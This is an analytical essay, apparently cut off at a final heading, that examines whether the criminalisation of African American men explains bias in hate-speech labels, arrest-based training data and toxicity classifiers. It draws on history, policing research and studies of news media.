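# The criminalisation of African American men as an explanation of bias in machine learning datasets

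## What criminalisation means and how it enters the study of datasets

Criminalisation is the process through which a society comes to define, perceive and treat a group as criminal, in its laws, institutions and everyday judgements. Sociologists, criminologists and psychologists have studied it for decades, and much of the American work concerns Black men. More recently, the subject has entered machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. Researchers found that these examples often link words such as "hateful", "aggressive" or "criminal" more readily to the language, faces or records of Black men than to those of other people, and some looked to the older research on criminalisation for an explanation.

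In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) studied a public collection of nearly 100,000 tweets that workers on a crowdsourcing platform had labelled. They reported that tweets in language classed as African American and male were up to 77% more likely than others to be labelled "hateful". They described this finding as "consistent with broad social science research on the criminalization of African American men".

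The phrase "consistent with" leaves open whether criminalisation produced the labels or whether the labels only look like something it would produce. The works that Kim and colleagues list concern media portrayals, encounters with police and opinions on policing policy, and none of them is about people sorting tweets. Kim and colleagues also call their own evidence "suggestive because it is associational".

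### What the word covers

Criminalising an act means making it illegal, but the word also applies to turning a person into a criminal, and passing a law is only one way to do that. Fergusson (2022), in *Young people, antisocial behavior and unemployment*, reviewed how British criminologists and legal scholars use the term and distinguished three modes. Legislators can outlaw conduct, need or anger can push people into breaking the law, or others can impute criminality to people who have broken no law, because their behaviour resembles a crime or is taken as a warning sign of one. The third mode matters most for labelled tweets and images, since an annotator (the person, or now often the language model, who assigns the labels) passes no laws. In academic writing, the word usually also implies that the treatment is unjust, which makes it easy to assume an injustice before anybody has shown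 one.

Criminalisation has three layers. The institutional layer consists of law, policing and records, the cultural layer of circulating images and beliefs, and the individual layer of what a person perceives or feels when meeting a man or reading his words. The criminal stereotype, which is the belief or automatic association that links Black men with crime and danger, belongs to the cultural and individual layers, so it is only part of criminalisation.

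In practice, the layers reinforce each other. For *Punished* (2011), the sociologist Victor Rios followed Black and Latino boys in Oakland, California, for three years. He distinguished material criminalisation, such as police harassment, school suspension and incarceration, from symbolic criminalisation, such as surveillance, profiling and stigma. Police, schools, shops and families together made up what he called the youth control complex. His earlier interview study, *The Hyper-Criminalization of Black and Latino Male Youth* (2006), describes a boy named Jose whose mother, repeating his probation officer's advice, began telling him to stop wearing baggy trousers.

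But the layers can also come apart:

- **Institutions without hostile perception.** Rios counted 42 citations among the Oakland boys, for things like loitering or a badly fitted bicycle helmet. Some boys missed their court dates or couldn't pay, and warrants or probation followed. A clerk who processes such a warrant need hold no opinion about Black boys at all. The missed date is enough.
- **Culture without institutions.** A 2009 Discovery Channel documentary claimed that Oakland had "ten thousand gang members". A viewer a thousand miles away takes in that image without any contact with Oakland's police, and can know it well while disbelieving it.
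- **Perception without a record.** A security guard who follows a boy around a shop has acted on a perception. If nothing else happens, no file anywhere contains the event.

These differences determine what a dataset can reflect. Arrest records can reflect the consequences of the missed court date but not the guard's suspicion. Labels on tweets can reflect a reaction much like the guard's, even though the police played no part in the labelling.

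### From a label to a detection system

Labelled data are examples that each come with a category. To build a hate speech detector, a team collects posts and annotators assign each one a category. A training procedure then adjusts a program until its outputs match those categories as closely as possible. The resulting classifier can label new posts, and a company deploys it on live traffic as a detection system. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes labels as the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate. Training has no other standard of correctness, so the classifier learns annotators' consistent mistakes as readily as their sound judgements.

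*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) identifies the points on this path where harm can arise, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to misuse after deployment. Criminalisation could enter at four of them.

The mix of language in a dataset depends heavily on who gathered it and how. *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) sorted three hate speech datasets by dialect. One held 8,099 tweets in African American English and 3,534 in Standard American English, while another held 4,177 and 43,330. If the tweets a team gathers in one dialect are unusually rude, the dataset will link that dialect to rudeness even if the annotators work carefully.

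An annotator may react to the presumed writer of a text as well as to the words. Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove this source of bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models matched texts in two dialects, and all 19 were more likely to mark the African American version as angry.

Datasets often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for something that can't be measured directly. Developers of tools that predict reoffending train them on rearrest, because nobody has a record of every offence. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) points out that a group with a higher arrest rate per crime has a higher probability of rearrest without necessarily having a higher risk of reoffending. The institutional layer enters these data without an annotator, because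 the label comes from police decisions made before researchers were involved.

Developers now commonly start from a language model trained on vast amounts of web text, so the model has already learned whatever that text associates with Black men before anyone labels the new data. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined collections of such text and estimated that more than a quarter of the African American English texts in one of them, C4, may be unsuitable for a model to generate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. That figure deserves some caution because the three judges, all native speakers of the dialect, barely agreed on which texts were stereotyped.

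Classifiers tend to learn the patterns in their labels. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on labelled tweets and found that in almost every case they put Black-aligned tweets into the negative categories at higher rates. A deployed classifier typically outputs a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a post is removed. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English on average. A harmless post that scores 0.54 would stay up if the threshold were 0.6 but be removed if it were 0.5. The same threshold applies to everyone, but it has a greater effect on the group whose posts tend to score higher, and Ghimire regards this seemingly neutral policy as the more worrying harm.

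### African American English as a stand-in for race

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Its speakers can use "be" for habitual action ("he be driving" means he regularly drives) and can leave out "is" where Standard American English (SAE) requires it. AAE is common among African Americans, but it isn't a racial trait. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, point out that some African Americans don't speak it and some of its speakers belong to other groups, though it is closely tied to particular African American communities.

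Researchers use African American English (AAE) as a proxy for race mainly because they have nothing better. Tweets don't record the writer's race, and many names on Twitter are invented. Blodgett and colleagues took 59.2 million geotagged tweets from 2013, looked up the racial make-up of the census area each came from (typically 600 to 3,000 residents), and averaged the figures for each user. A statistical model then learned which words are associated with which populations. It estimates the mix of these populations' language in each tweet separately, so a tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still be classified as not AAE if its words are more closely associated with other populations.

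The output passed some reasonable checks. For example, phrases built like "I be tripping" were about twelve times as frequent in the tweets aligned with African Americans as in those aligned with white users. But Blodgett and colleagues called the census averages a "rough proxy" for who an author is and where they live.

Later researchers have relied heavily on this classifier, sometimes for text very different from tweets. Deas and colleagues had their native speakers read web documents that it had marked as AAE. The readers found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the classifier was barely confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Web documents are a harsh test for a tool built on tweets, but the result shows that the classifier can respond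 to words associated with Black culture in text that contains no AAE.

Any study that uses the proxy has two limits. First, its results concern a way of writing, so they leave out Black men who write in SAE, and gender usually has to be guessed separately from the same text. Second, the classifier's mistakes may not be random. Random mistakes would mostly blur a real difference between groups, but Blodgett and colleagues found disguised spellings of swear words among the terms most typical of the African American tweets. One such word could make the classifier more likely to label a tweet "AAE" and an annotator more likely to label it "abusive". The two labels would then be correlated whatever the annotator thought about Black people.

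### Disparity, label bias and criminalisation

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) repeats a warning from Blodgett and others (2020) that work on "bias" in language technology is often vague about what the harm is and who suffers it. The word can refer to at least three things. A disparity is a difference between groups in how often a label is given, whatever its cause. Label bias occurs when the gap between a label and what it is meant to record is larger for one group than for another. Criminalisation, the third, is a possible cause of either a disparity or label bias.

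An invented example shows the difference between disparity and label bias. A team collects 1,000 posts in AAE and 1,000 in SAE and asks annotators to mark every post that contains a swear word from a fixed list. The AAE posts come mostly from friends chatting late at night, while many of the SAE posts come from shops and newspapers. The annotators mark 300 AAE posts and 100 SAE posts, a disparity of three to one, but a second check finds no mistakes, so there is no label bias.

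If the category were called "hateful" instead, the same marks could contain severe label bias, even though the disparity would be unchanged. For example, if careful readers who know both dialects found 20 truly hateful posts in each group, all of them among the marked ones, then 280 of the 980 harmless AAE posts (29%) would carry a false label, compared with 80 of the 980 harmless SAE posts (8%).

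The arithmetic is general. Let *p* be the share of a group's posts that truly belong to the category, *t* the share of those that annotators mark, and *f* the share of the remaining posts that they mark by mistake. The rate at which the group receives the label is

*r* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

A disparity is a difference between the groups in *r*, while label bias is a difference in *t* or *f*. In the swear-word version only *p* differs between the groups, and in the "hateful" version only *f* does. Differences in *p*, *t* and *f* can also cancel out, so a dataset with equal labelling rates can still have label bias. Errors that affect both groups equally are label noise, which, according to *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022), researchers have studied far more than label bias.

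Researchers can reread tweets to estimate *p*. They cannot do the same with arrest data, which omit offences that led to no arrest. They also cannot assume that the missing offences resemble the recorded ones. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) used incident-level crime data to show that arrests for violent crime are not a random sample of the offences people commit.

Criminalisation doesn't appear in the formula because it could act on any of the variables. The false positive share *f* might be high for AAE because annotators imagine a dangerous man behind the words, because they don't understand the dialect, or because they just count swear words. Label bias therefore doesn't prove criminalisation. Criminalisation can also act on *p*. Once on probation, the boys Rios followed could be arrested for spending time with their friends. A record that such a boy broke the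 terms of his probation is accurate even though criminalisation made his behaviour an offence, so accurate labels don't rule criminalisation out.

### When a resemblance is an explanation

Police treat Black men harshly, and annotators judge language associated with them harshly. That likeness is enough for an analogy, but a researcher who uses criminalisation to explain dataset bias must show how one leads to the other. This requires identifying which layer of criminalisation acted and at which point between collection and deployment, and giving grounds for thinking that the labels would have been different without it.

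Criminalisation could bias the labelling of tweets if an annotator reads a post in AAE, pictures a Black man, feels some of the threat that the criminal stereotype attaches to him, and picks "hateful" where the same content in SAE would have passed. Any of these steps could fail. For example, the annotator may not recognise the dialect, or may recognise it without picturing anyone in particular. Sabadin and colleagues attribute over-flagging to systems that classify messages by vocabulary and surface form and miss what a message does. This explanation doesn't require annotators to picture Black men.

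Criminality is also a different category from hate speech, which the dataset defined as "language used to express hatred towards a targeted individual or group". Kim and colleagues connect the two by saying that media portray Black men as "threatening, hateful, and presumed criminals", but it isn't obvious that stereotyping Black men as criminals also means stereotyping them as bigots. They recommend the right kind of test, an experiment that varies the language features directly and observes what happens to the labels.

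The link between criminalisation and the labels is much more direct for arrest records, because the police practices that social scientists describe also generate the labels. The claim that data reflect the criminalisation of Black men may therefore be close to a literal description of one dataset but only a loose comparison for another. Assessing the claim for each kind of data requires asking whether something the social scientists identified affected the labels, and whether the labels would change without it.

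## How Black men came to be treated as a criminal class

When slavery ended, former Confederate states began writing the criminalisation of Black people into law through the Black Codes, the first of which they passed within months of the end of the Civil War in 1865. *The Foundational Lawlessness of the Law Itself* (Muhammad, 2022) describes how these codes created new vagrancy offences, raised the penalties for felonies and outlawed interracial socialising. They also defined parental neglect so broadly that officials could take Black children from their parents and auction them to former slaveholders.

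The Fourteenth Amendment and new civil rights laws ended the Black Codes, so legislators turned to criminal laws that didn't mention race. The Thirteenth Amendment, which had abolished slavery, still allowed forced labour as punishment for a crime. Georgia, for example, leased its convicts to railway camps, mines and plantations, so a conviction there could return a freed man to forced labour.

### What the 1890 census counted

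The 1890 census was the first to measure a generation of Black Americans born after slavery. Black people made up 12% of the population and 30% of prison inmates, according to Harvard Magazine's *Profile of Harvard Kennedy School historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad* (2018). Muhammad argues in *The Condemnation of Blackness* (2010) that many white Americans, both liberal and conservative, took figures like these as proof of Black inferiority. Statistics was becoming essential to the social sciences, and white Northerners had known Black people mostly through anecdote, so the census figures looked like neutral evidence. Muhammad also asks why Irish, Italian and Polish immigrants gradually shed their reputation for crime while Black Americans did not.

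The two percentages imply that a Black person was about three times as likely as anyone else to be in prison on the day of the count. But the size of a group's prison population depends on more than how often its members break the law. Roughly,

prisoners = offences × share of offences that lead to prison × average time served

Muhammad's 2022 essay cites historian Kali Gross's figures for late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, where Black women served 14.1 months on average and white women 8.5 months for similar offences. If offending and conviction rates were equal, that difference alone would put about 1.7 times as large a share of Black women in prison on any given day. If sentences differed as much across the whole country, and police and courts were also 1.9 times as likely to imprison a Black offender, the entire threefold gap would appear without any difference in offending. Offending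 may well have differed in 1890, but a count of prisoners couldn't show whether it did, because the count reflected only the combined effect of offending, the likelihood of imprisonment and sentence length. In the notation used earlier for labels, commentators had mistaken *r*, the rate at which a group received the label "prisoner", for *p*, the share of the group to whom it truly applied.

The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois studied crime in *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899), a survey of the city's Black population. He accepted that crime was a serious problem there, but he traced it to the aftermath of slavery, migration to the city and the prejudice that shut Black people out of decent work. He also doubted that crime was measured fairly. He wrote that courts favoured the rich over the poor and whites over Black people, and that a trading city punished petty theft severely but was lenient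 about embezzlement. Both arguments can be true. His explanation of the causes doesn't rule out accurate prison figures, but if he was right about the courts, those figures were not a fair measure of who broke the law.

By the 1930s, the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Edwin Sutherland were questioning the validity of national crime statistics, according to SuperSummary's study guide to Muhammad's *The Condemnation of Blackness*. Muhammad cites the historian Carl Suddler's finding that heavier police surveillance of Black youths in New York, from the 1930s on, inflated the crime rates recorded there. Researchers still debate the validity of arrest records when developers use them as labels.

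### An image that others can use

In *The Color of Crime* (1998), the legal scholar Katheryn Russell (now Russell-Brown) used the word "criminalblackman" to describe how completely Americans had merged the ideas of "criminal" and "Black man". She attributes this mainly to ideas and images. Her evidence includes racial hoaxes, in which someone invents a crime or blames a real one on an invented culprit of another race. Charles Stuart in Boston and Susan Smith in South Carolina each committed a crime and told police that a Black man had done it.

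Someone would tell such a lie only if they expected people to believe it. The lie can also bring the stereotype into official records, because officers who believe it will look for men who fit the description. Russell also discusses the Tawana Brawley hoax, in which the accused were white men. But the famous hoaxes are known partly because they were exposed, and a handful of them can't show how common the belief was or how much it affected ordinary policing. Surveys and studies of news coverage are better evidence of how widely people hold the criminal stereotype.

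### Policing and punishment in Oakland

Rios puts more weight on what institutions do. For *Punished*, he closely followed 40 Black and Latino boys and interviewed 78 other young people. Each of the 40 could name at least six close friends and relatives who were behind bars. All of them rated their own risk of incarceration in the next few months at four or five out of five.

Rios's 2006 article gives more detail on how a first arrest affects other parts of a boy's life. It draws on interviews with 20 Black and 20 Latino boys aged 14 to 18 in Oakland, San Francisco and Berkeley. Thirty had been arrested, and Rios used the other ten as a comparison group. Of the 30, 28 had been arrested only for non-violent offences, such as vandalism, petty theft or burglary. Courts assigned 24 of them a probation officer, and 18 of those boys met the officer at school or at a community centre, where everybody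 could see. Teachers and centre staff reported misbehaviour to the officer, and some parents began asking when the next arrest would come.

Some boys then decided to act the part. Ronny, a 16-year-old from Berkeley, told Rios that he "started to act like a thug even if I wasn't one". If his account is right, criminalisation can produce some of the offending that later appears to justify it. But Rios also reports that many boys kept out of trouble while they were closely supervised, and that their chances of rearrest rose once the supervision ended. He attributes the relapse to the supervision itself, which he says had taught them to behave only under threat. The supervision may simply have restrained boys who would otherwise have offended.

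Rios links the daily encounters to a longer history of job losses, racial politics and harsher laws. Oakland's industry declined just as the children of Black wartime migrants were growing up, and officials tied schools and recreation programmes more closely to the police. In 2000, California voters passed Proposition 21, which lowered the damage threshold for felony graffiti from $50,000 to $400.

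Police also kept a gang database, and Rios describes officers adding young men to it for wearing a certain colour or associating with known gang members. This data label, sometimes based on an officer's judgement about clothing, made prosecutors more likely to try a young man as a gang member for any later crime, which meant a longer sentence.

The fieldwork is good evidence of how such a process works, but weaker evidence of how common it is. For the 2006 interviews, Rios asked youth workers and teachers to help him find "criminalized" youth, so the sample was bound to contain them. Neither group of 40 included white boys with similar records, which makes it harder to separate the effect of race from the effects of poverty and a prior arrest. The danger was also real, as Rios regularly came across knives and guns during his three years in the field, often in paper bags a few feet from the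 boys.

### Government as the cause

Oakland could be a special case. Hinton and Cook, in *The Mass Criminalization of Black Americans* (2021), reviewed the historical literature on the whole country from the colonial era to the present. They attribute criminalisation to the state, whose officials at every level of government used criminal law, policing and imprisonment to exert social control in mostly Black communities.

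Hinton's own research concerns the 1960s. As Muhammad summarises it, President Lyndon Johnson's administration began funding local policing in 1965, alongside its better-known anti-poverty programmes. Federal money for social services increasingly went through police departments, and officials came to treat Black poverty as a sign of future crime. When crime rose, they concluded that they had spent too little on policing. Hinton argues that the policy had helped to increase crime, so the figures officials used to justify more policing were partly a result of that policy.

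The legal scholar Michelle Alexander made the best-known version of the argument in *The New Jim Crow* (2010). Jim Crow was the system of laws that segregated Black Southerners and kept them from voting until the 1960s. Alexander calls mass incarceration a "well-disguised system of racialized social control" that works in a way strikingly similar to Jim Crow. Forman (2012) sets out her case in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration* before criticising it.

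Politicians such as Barry Goldwater and Richard Nixon campaigned on crime to win over white voters who were uneasy about civil rights. The War on Drugs then filled prisons under laws that never mentioned race. Black and white Americans used drugs at about the same rate, but police were far likelier to arrest Black users. A felony conviction gave states legal grounds to take away a person's vote, and could keep that person out of public housing or a job long after the sentence ended. The Society Pages' *Historical Roots of Racialized Mass Incarceration* (2021) reports that one in 16 Black adults can't vote because of a felony conviction. Alexander traces mass incarceration from politics through law and policing, and argues that it has made criminality part of what it means to be Black, especially for men.

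### Forman's objection

James Forman Jr., a legal scholar who spent six years as a public defender in Washington, D.C., also opposes mass incarceration, but he disagrees with Alexander about what caused it. Reported street crime quadrupled between 1959 and 1971, and the homicide rate doubled between 1963 and 1974. Increases that large could frighten voters without a racist campaign, and many of the frightened voters were Black. In Harlem in the late 1960s, activists from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, demanded longer minimum sentences for muggers and drug dealers, and the city's leading Black newspaper wanted mandatory life terms for some dealers.

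Forman then turns to Washington, where Black officials have had real power over punishment. The city's population was 51% Black when he wrote, and every mayor since it gained home rule in 1973 had been Black. One in 21 adults in Washington was in jail or prison, or on probation or parole, compared with one in 25 in Detroit, a mostly Black city in a mostly white state. If white hostility or indifference explained mass incarceration, Washington's rate should have been lower.

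As Forman concedes, the comparison is imperfect because federal prosecutors handle most adult crime in Washington and the White House appoints the judges. But the city council sets the penalties and could choose to be lenient, as it did in 1994 when it abolished mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent drug offences.

He also thinks Alexander's focus on drugs gives a wrong picture of who is in prison. In 2006, half of all state prisoners were serving time for violent offences and a fifth for drug offences. He estimates that drug offenders made up just under a quarter of the 2.3 million people in all American prisons and jails. Even if all of them had been released, the United States would still have had the largest prison system in the world.

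Alexander had anticipated the point about Black support. She wrote that poor Black neighbourhoods never got to choose good schools, investment or job training, only between rampant crime and more prisons. *The Abandonment* (Street, 2017), a review of a later book by Forman, similarly notes that Black residents wanted both a crackdown on crime and a "Marshall Plan" of large-scale investment. Forman grants that this reply works for people in poor neighbourhoods, but he doesn't think it applies to the Washington council, which regularly heard public defenders propose education and job training instead of harsher laws and often voted for the harsher laws anyway.

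Muhammad answers that Black support for punishment doesn't change how the crisis came about, and that Black officials had promised safety that the criminal justice system could never deliver. Hinton goes further, arguing that criminalisation partly caused the rise in crime. But by Forman's figures, crime was already rising before the federal programme of 1965, so the programme can't have started the rise, though it may have made it worse.

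On balance, the objection seriously weakens the claim that white backlash, acting through the drug war, was enough to produce mass incarceration. Much of the rest of the argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on who voted for the laws. Forman himself accepts that politicians exploited racial fear, that drug enforcement discriminates, that convictions make people permanent outcasts, and that young, poor Black men suffer from the stigma even if they have never been arrested.

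His figures also suggest that some records misstate offending more than others. Drug arrests differ by race far more than drug use does. The Black arrest rate for murder was seven to eight times the white rate, but criminologists regard arrests for murder and robbery as the most reliable guide to who commits those crimes. A dataset of drug arrests is therefore much weaker evidence of differences in behaviour than a dataset of murder arrests, although both reflect a criminal justice system that treats Black men harshly.

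The risk of imprisonment also differs by class. Among Black men born in the late 1960s, those who dropped out of high school had a 59% chance of going to prison at some point in their lives, compared with 5% for those who had attended college. Forman concludes that prison can't define what it means to be Black in the way that Jim Crow once did, but adds that in racial profiling skin colour routinely counts for more than money or degrees. The criminal stereotype can therefore affect Black men who are unlikely to go to prison. This matters for labelled text because an annotator who imagines that a tweet's author is a Black man knows nothing about his education.

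### Why the literature speaks of men

The racial gap has often been at least as wide among women as among men, although men make up most prisoners, the feared figure in Russell's hoaxes is a man, and Rios chose to study boys. Muhammad collects the evidence from recent historians. In Tennessee in 1868, Black men were 60% of male prisoners, while every female prisoner was Black. In Georgia, from the end of slavery until 1908, women were only 3% of the felons whom the state leased out, yet Black women were 98% of female prisoners. During the drug war of the 1980s and 1990s, drug arrests of Black women rose by 828%, twice the increase for Black men and three times the increase for white women.

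Gross explains the gap among women by what she calls an "exclusionary politics of protection". Law and custom held that women should be protected, but courts often denied Black women that protection. Philadelphia newspapers depicted them as huge, brutish "colored Amazons". The historian Tera Agyepong found that staff at an Illinois institution for girls described the Black girls as the most violent, although they were typically younger than the white girls and many had committed no crime. Officials had sent those girls there because there were no homes for Black children who needed care.

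In these cases, Black women were stereotyped as criminals partly by being portrayed as masculine. The history therefore gives good reason to expect bias against Black men, but much less reason to expect that Black women would escape it. Kim and colleagues report a bias against tweets classed as African American and male. Comparing these tweets with white men's tweets can't show that gender matters, because that requires a comparison with tweets classed as African American and female.

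## The criminal stereotype in news media and public belief

A 2003 article by the communication researcher Mary Beth Oliver makes the most direct connection between the news media and the criminalisation of Black men. She argues that news programmes show Black men as dangerous suspects, that this leads viewers to associate Black men with violence, and that the association then affects how viewers remember and judge particular men. She drew on both academic research and newspaper reports of police shootings.

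The Opportunity Agenda, an American advocacy organisation, describes much the same chain in a literature review and adds that many of the studies refer to race without separating men from women. Each step in the chain needs its own evidence. Viewers might discount a distorted picture, or they might have learned the stereotype elsewhere, since it was certainly in circulation long before television.

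### Suspects on the local news

Researchers can't show that news coverage exaggerates without comparing it with something outside the news. Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, compared it with arrest figures. They sampled 116 local news programmes that Los Angeles stations broadcast between October 1995 and June 1996, and student coders recorded the race of each suspect. Dixon and Linz excluded every story about O. J. Simpson, the former football star tried for murder, because one famous defendant would have distorted the count.

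| Group | Suspects on the news | Arrests | Felony suspects on the news | Felony arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 37% | 21% | 44% | 25% |
| Latino | 29% | 47% | 34% | 47% |
| White | 21% | 28% | 18% | 23% |

The first figure for Black people had a margin of error of seven points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Latinos appeared as suspects much less often than their arrests would predict, so the news didn't exaggerate crime by minorities in general. There were nearly four Black suspects on screen for every Black police officer, but more than two white officers for every white suspect.

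Dixon and Linz compared news coverage with arrest rates, which they acknowledged may reflect discrimination. If so, the news exaggerated Black offending even more than their figures suggest. But stations also prefer violent crime, which could make the figures overstate the exaggeration. In *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar counted 3,014 crime stories on Los Angeles television in 1996 and 1997. Murder made up 17% of the stories but less than 1% of crime in the county.

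Gilliam and Iyengar concluded that the Black share of crime news was "not that much out of line" with the Black arrest rate. Their figures imply that about a third of the violent suspects the news identified were Black, which is close to what Dixon and Linz found. The two teams therefore saw similar coverage and disagreed mainly about what to compare it with. Even comparing coverage with felony arrests doesn't settle this, because most felony arrests are for property crimes. Some of the apparent racial distortion probably came from the stations' preference for violent stories, though viewers would have seen the same suspects whatever the cause.

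News coverage also differed in how it presented Black and white suspects. Entman (1992), in *Blacks in the News*, studied four Chicago stations and found that their ordinary crime coverage made Black people look more physically threatening. Dixon and Linz report his figures: the news showed 38% of accused Black people held by a police officer, compared with 18% of accused white people, and named 49% of Black suspects, compared with 65% of white suspects. These differences can be assessed without crime statistics because everyone compared had been accused of a crime.

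News reports of crime seem to differ by race even when they are about famous people. *Media Stereotypes*, a review chapter by Dixon, cites a 2011 study by Mastro, Blecha and Atwell Seate on athletes in the news. They found that reports emphasised crimes by Black athletes more than crimes by white athletes and were less sympathetic to the Black athletes.

All the Los Angeles and Chicago figures so far are from the 1990s or earlier. Dixon's *Good Guys Are Still Always in White?*, published online in 2015 and in print in 2017, examined Los Angeles newscasts from 2008 to 2012 and found that the news now portrayed Black people accurately as suspects, victims and officers. The remaining distortion mostly favoured white people, who made up 35% of the homicide victims on television but 13% of those in crime reports, according to the Journalist's Resource's *Racial bias and news media reporting*.

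Dixon and Charlotte Williams found something similar in national news: Black people were now under-represented as both offenders and victims. The Daily Illini's *Television news misrepresents Latinos and Muslims, University professor finds* (2015) reports that the Black share of homicide victims on television was 26% lower than in reality. It was 11% higher for white victims and 14% higher for other races. (These are presumably percentage points, since the gaps nearly cancel out.)

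Dixon suggests that Los Angeles stations may have shifted their coverage to Latino crime, and that the media may have moved on to immigration and terrorism. He also wanted a larger sample before anyone treated the change as established. Even so, the claim that television over-represents Black suspects now needs to be limited to a stated period. Dixon's own review chapter makes the claim in the present tense but supports it with studies from 2000 and 2003. The chapter also cites one 2017 study that found Black family members over-represented as suspects, so the improvement may not extend to every kind of story.

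If annotators absorbed the stereotype from television, they probably did so from older newscasts, or from some other part of the media.

### What viewers remembered and concluded

Gilliam and Iyengar also tested whether a suspect's race affects viewers. Between 1995 and 1997 they ran five experiments in which 2,331 residents of the Los Angeles area watched a 15-minute newscast. Some saw a murder story with a photograph of a Black suspect shown for five seconds. Others saw the same story with a white suspect or no suspect, and others saw no crime story. The researchers digitally altered the skin colour in the photographs, so the "Black" and "white" suspects were otherwise the same man.

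White viewers who saw the Black suspect supported harsh measures, such as the death penalty, about six percentage points more than those who saw no crime story. Their scores also rose by 17 points on a scale of "new racism", which includes beliefs that discrimination has ended and that Black people receive benefits they don't deserve.

Their answers on cruder stereotypes didn't change significantly. These included whether Black people are "law abiding", the closest the experiment came to a direct question about the criminal stereotype. The experiment is therefore good evidence that seeing a Black suspect affects white viewers' politics, but it gives little support to the idea that a single newscast teaches them to think of Black people as criminals. Gilliam and Iyengar call the effects modest and point out that five seconds of television is very little compared with a lifetime of learning.

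Black viewers reacted differently. Seeing a crime story reduced their support for harsh policies, and seeing a suspect of either race made them less likely to rate Black people negatively.

Of the people who saw no suspect, over 60% of those asked remembered seeing one, and in 70% of these cases they remembered a Black suspect. Gilliam and Iyengar found that fewer than half of the murder suspects on Los Angeles news were Black, so Black suspects made up a larger share of the false memories than of the murder suspects on the news.

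The University of Illinois News Bureau describes an experiment by Dixon and Azocar in which people watched news stories that didn't identify the suspects' race. Heavy news viewers were more likely to respond as though the suspects were Black. Their support for the death penalty rose, as did their belief that Black people face no structural barriers to success.

Oliver's own experiments were about mistaken identity. In *Caucasian viewers' memory of black and white criminal suspects in the news*, white participants watched a news story about a murder that showed a wanted poster of either a Black or a white man. They tried to pick the suspect from photographs immediately afterwards and again three months later. Those who had seen the white suspect became more likely over the three months to pick a Black man by mistake.

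Oliver and Dana Fonash then showed readers short newspaper stories about violent and non-violent crimes, with photographs of Black and white suspects. They reported in *Race and crime in the news* (2002) that white readers wrongly identified Black men more often than white men after the violent stories, but not after the non-violent ones. An association between Black men and violence fits this pattern better than the difficulty white people often have telling Black faces apart, which should have caused such mistakes after both types of story. Oliver told Police Magazine that such false memories "implicate all Black men rather than the specific individuals who are actually pictured".

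The evidence is mixed on whether a person has to be prejudiced to make these mistakes. In the wanted-poster experiment, people with anti-Black attitudes misidentified Black men more often. In the newspaper experiment, self-reported attitudes made no difference. If the second result is right, knowing the stereotype may be enough to cause the mistakes.

Not every experiment found an effect of race on judgement. In *"He was framed!" Framing criminal behavior in sports news*, participants read articles about an athlete involved in a crime. An accusing tone made them judge the athlete more culpable, but believing the athlete was Black did not.

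The memory studies are hard to apply to labelled data for a more general reason. They start with a crime and test whose face people associate with it, whereas an annotator starts with words that may suggest a Black writer and judges whether they are hateful. Somebody could picture most murderers as Black without picturing most Black men as murderers, just as most professional basketball players are tall but few tall people play professionally. Evidence on whether race leads people to suspect crime has to come from elsewhere, and some of the best concerns neighbourhoods.

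### Young Black men and perceived neighbourhood crime

*Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?* (Quillian and Pager, 2001) collects earlier surveys of what white Americans believed. In Detroit in 1976, 59% said that Black people were more prone to violence than white people. In a 1991 survey, 52% placed Black people at six or higher on a ten-point scale of aggressiveness or violence, and respondents endorsed this stereotype more often than any of the other four listed. These answers are decades old, so they can't show how common the belief is today. They also record only what people were willing to tell an interviewer.

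Quillian and Pager wanted to know whether the stereotype affects how people see a place they know well. They took surveys in which residents of Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore described crime in their own neighbourhoods, and matched the answers with census data and police records. In simplified form, their model was

perceived crime = *a* + *b* × measured crime + *c* × share of young Black men + other factors

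*c* was positive, whereas it should have been about zero if residents responded only to crime and the other measured conditions. Among 2,796 people surveyed in Chicago in the late 1970s, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of young Black men was associated with a 0.30 standard deviation increase in perceived crime. After Quillian and Pager controlled for police-recorded crime, reports from victims and neighbourhood income, the figure was still 0.23. The corresponding figure for recorded crime was 0.09.

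They then controlled for noise, insults in the street and the condition of houses and lawns, which trained observers had rated. The association weakened somewhat but remained strong. The Seattle survey of 1990 and the Baltimore survey of 1994 gave similar results, although in Seattle recorded crime had a slightly larger effect than race.

The study provides little evidence about men in particular. Baltimore had no figures for young Black men, so Quillian and Pager used the Black share of the whole population. In the other two cities, the two measures were so closely correlated that either gave nearly the same result. Residents may have reacted to young Black men, as Quillian and Pager suspect, or to Black neighbours in general.

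The evidence is mixed on whether Black people hold the stereotype as white people do. In Seattle, the share of young Black men had a clear effect on white residents' answers and almost none on Black residents' answers. In Chicago, the two groups didn't differ. According to Newswise, Sampson and Raudenbush found that the Black share of a neighbourhood predicted perceived disorder, such as litter and rowdiness, substantially better than measured disorder did. Black residents were just as susceptible to this effect as white ones. A team therefore can't assume that recruiting Black annotators would remove the stereotype from its labels, even though the Black viewers in Gilliam and Iyengar's experiment resisted it.

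### Whether the stereotype is accurate

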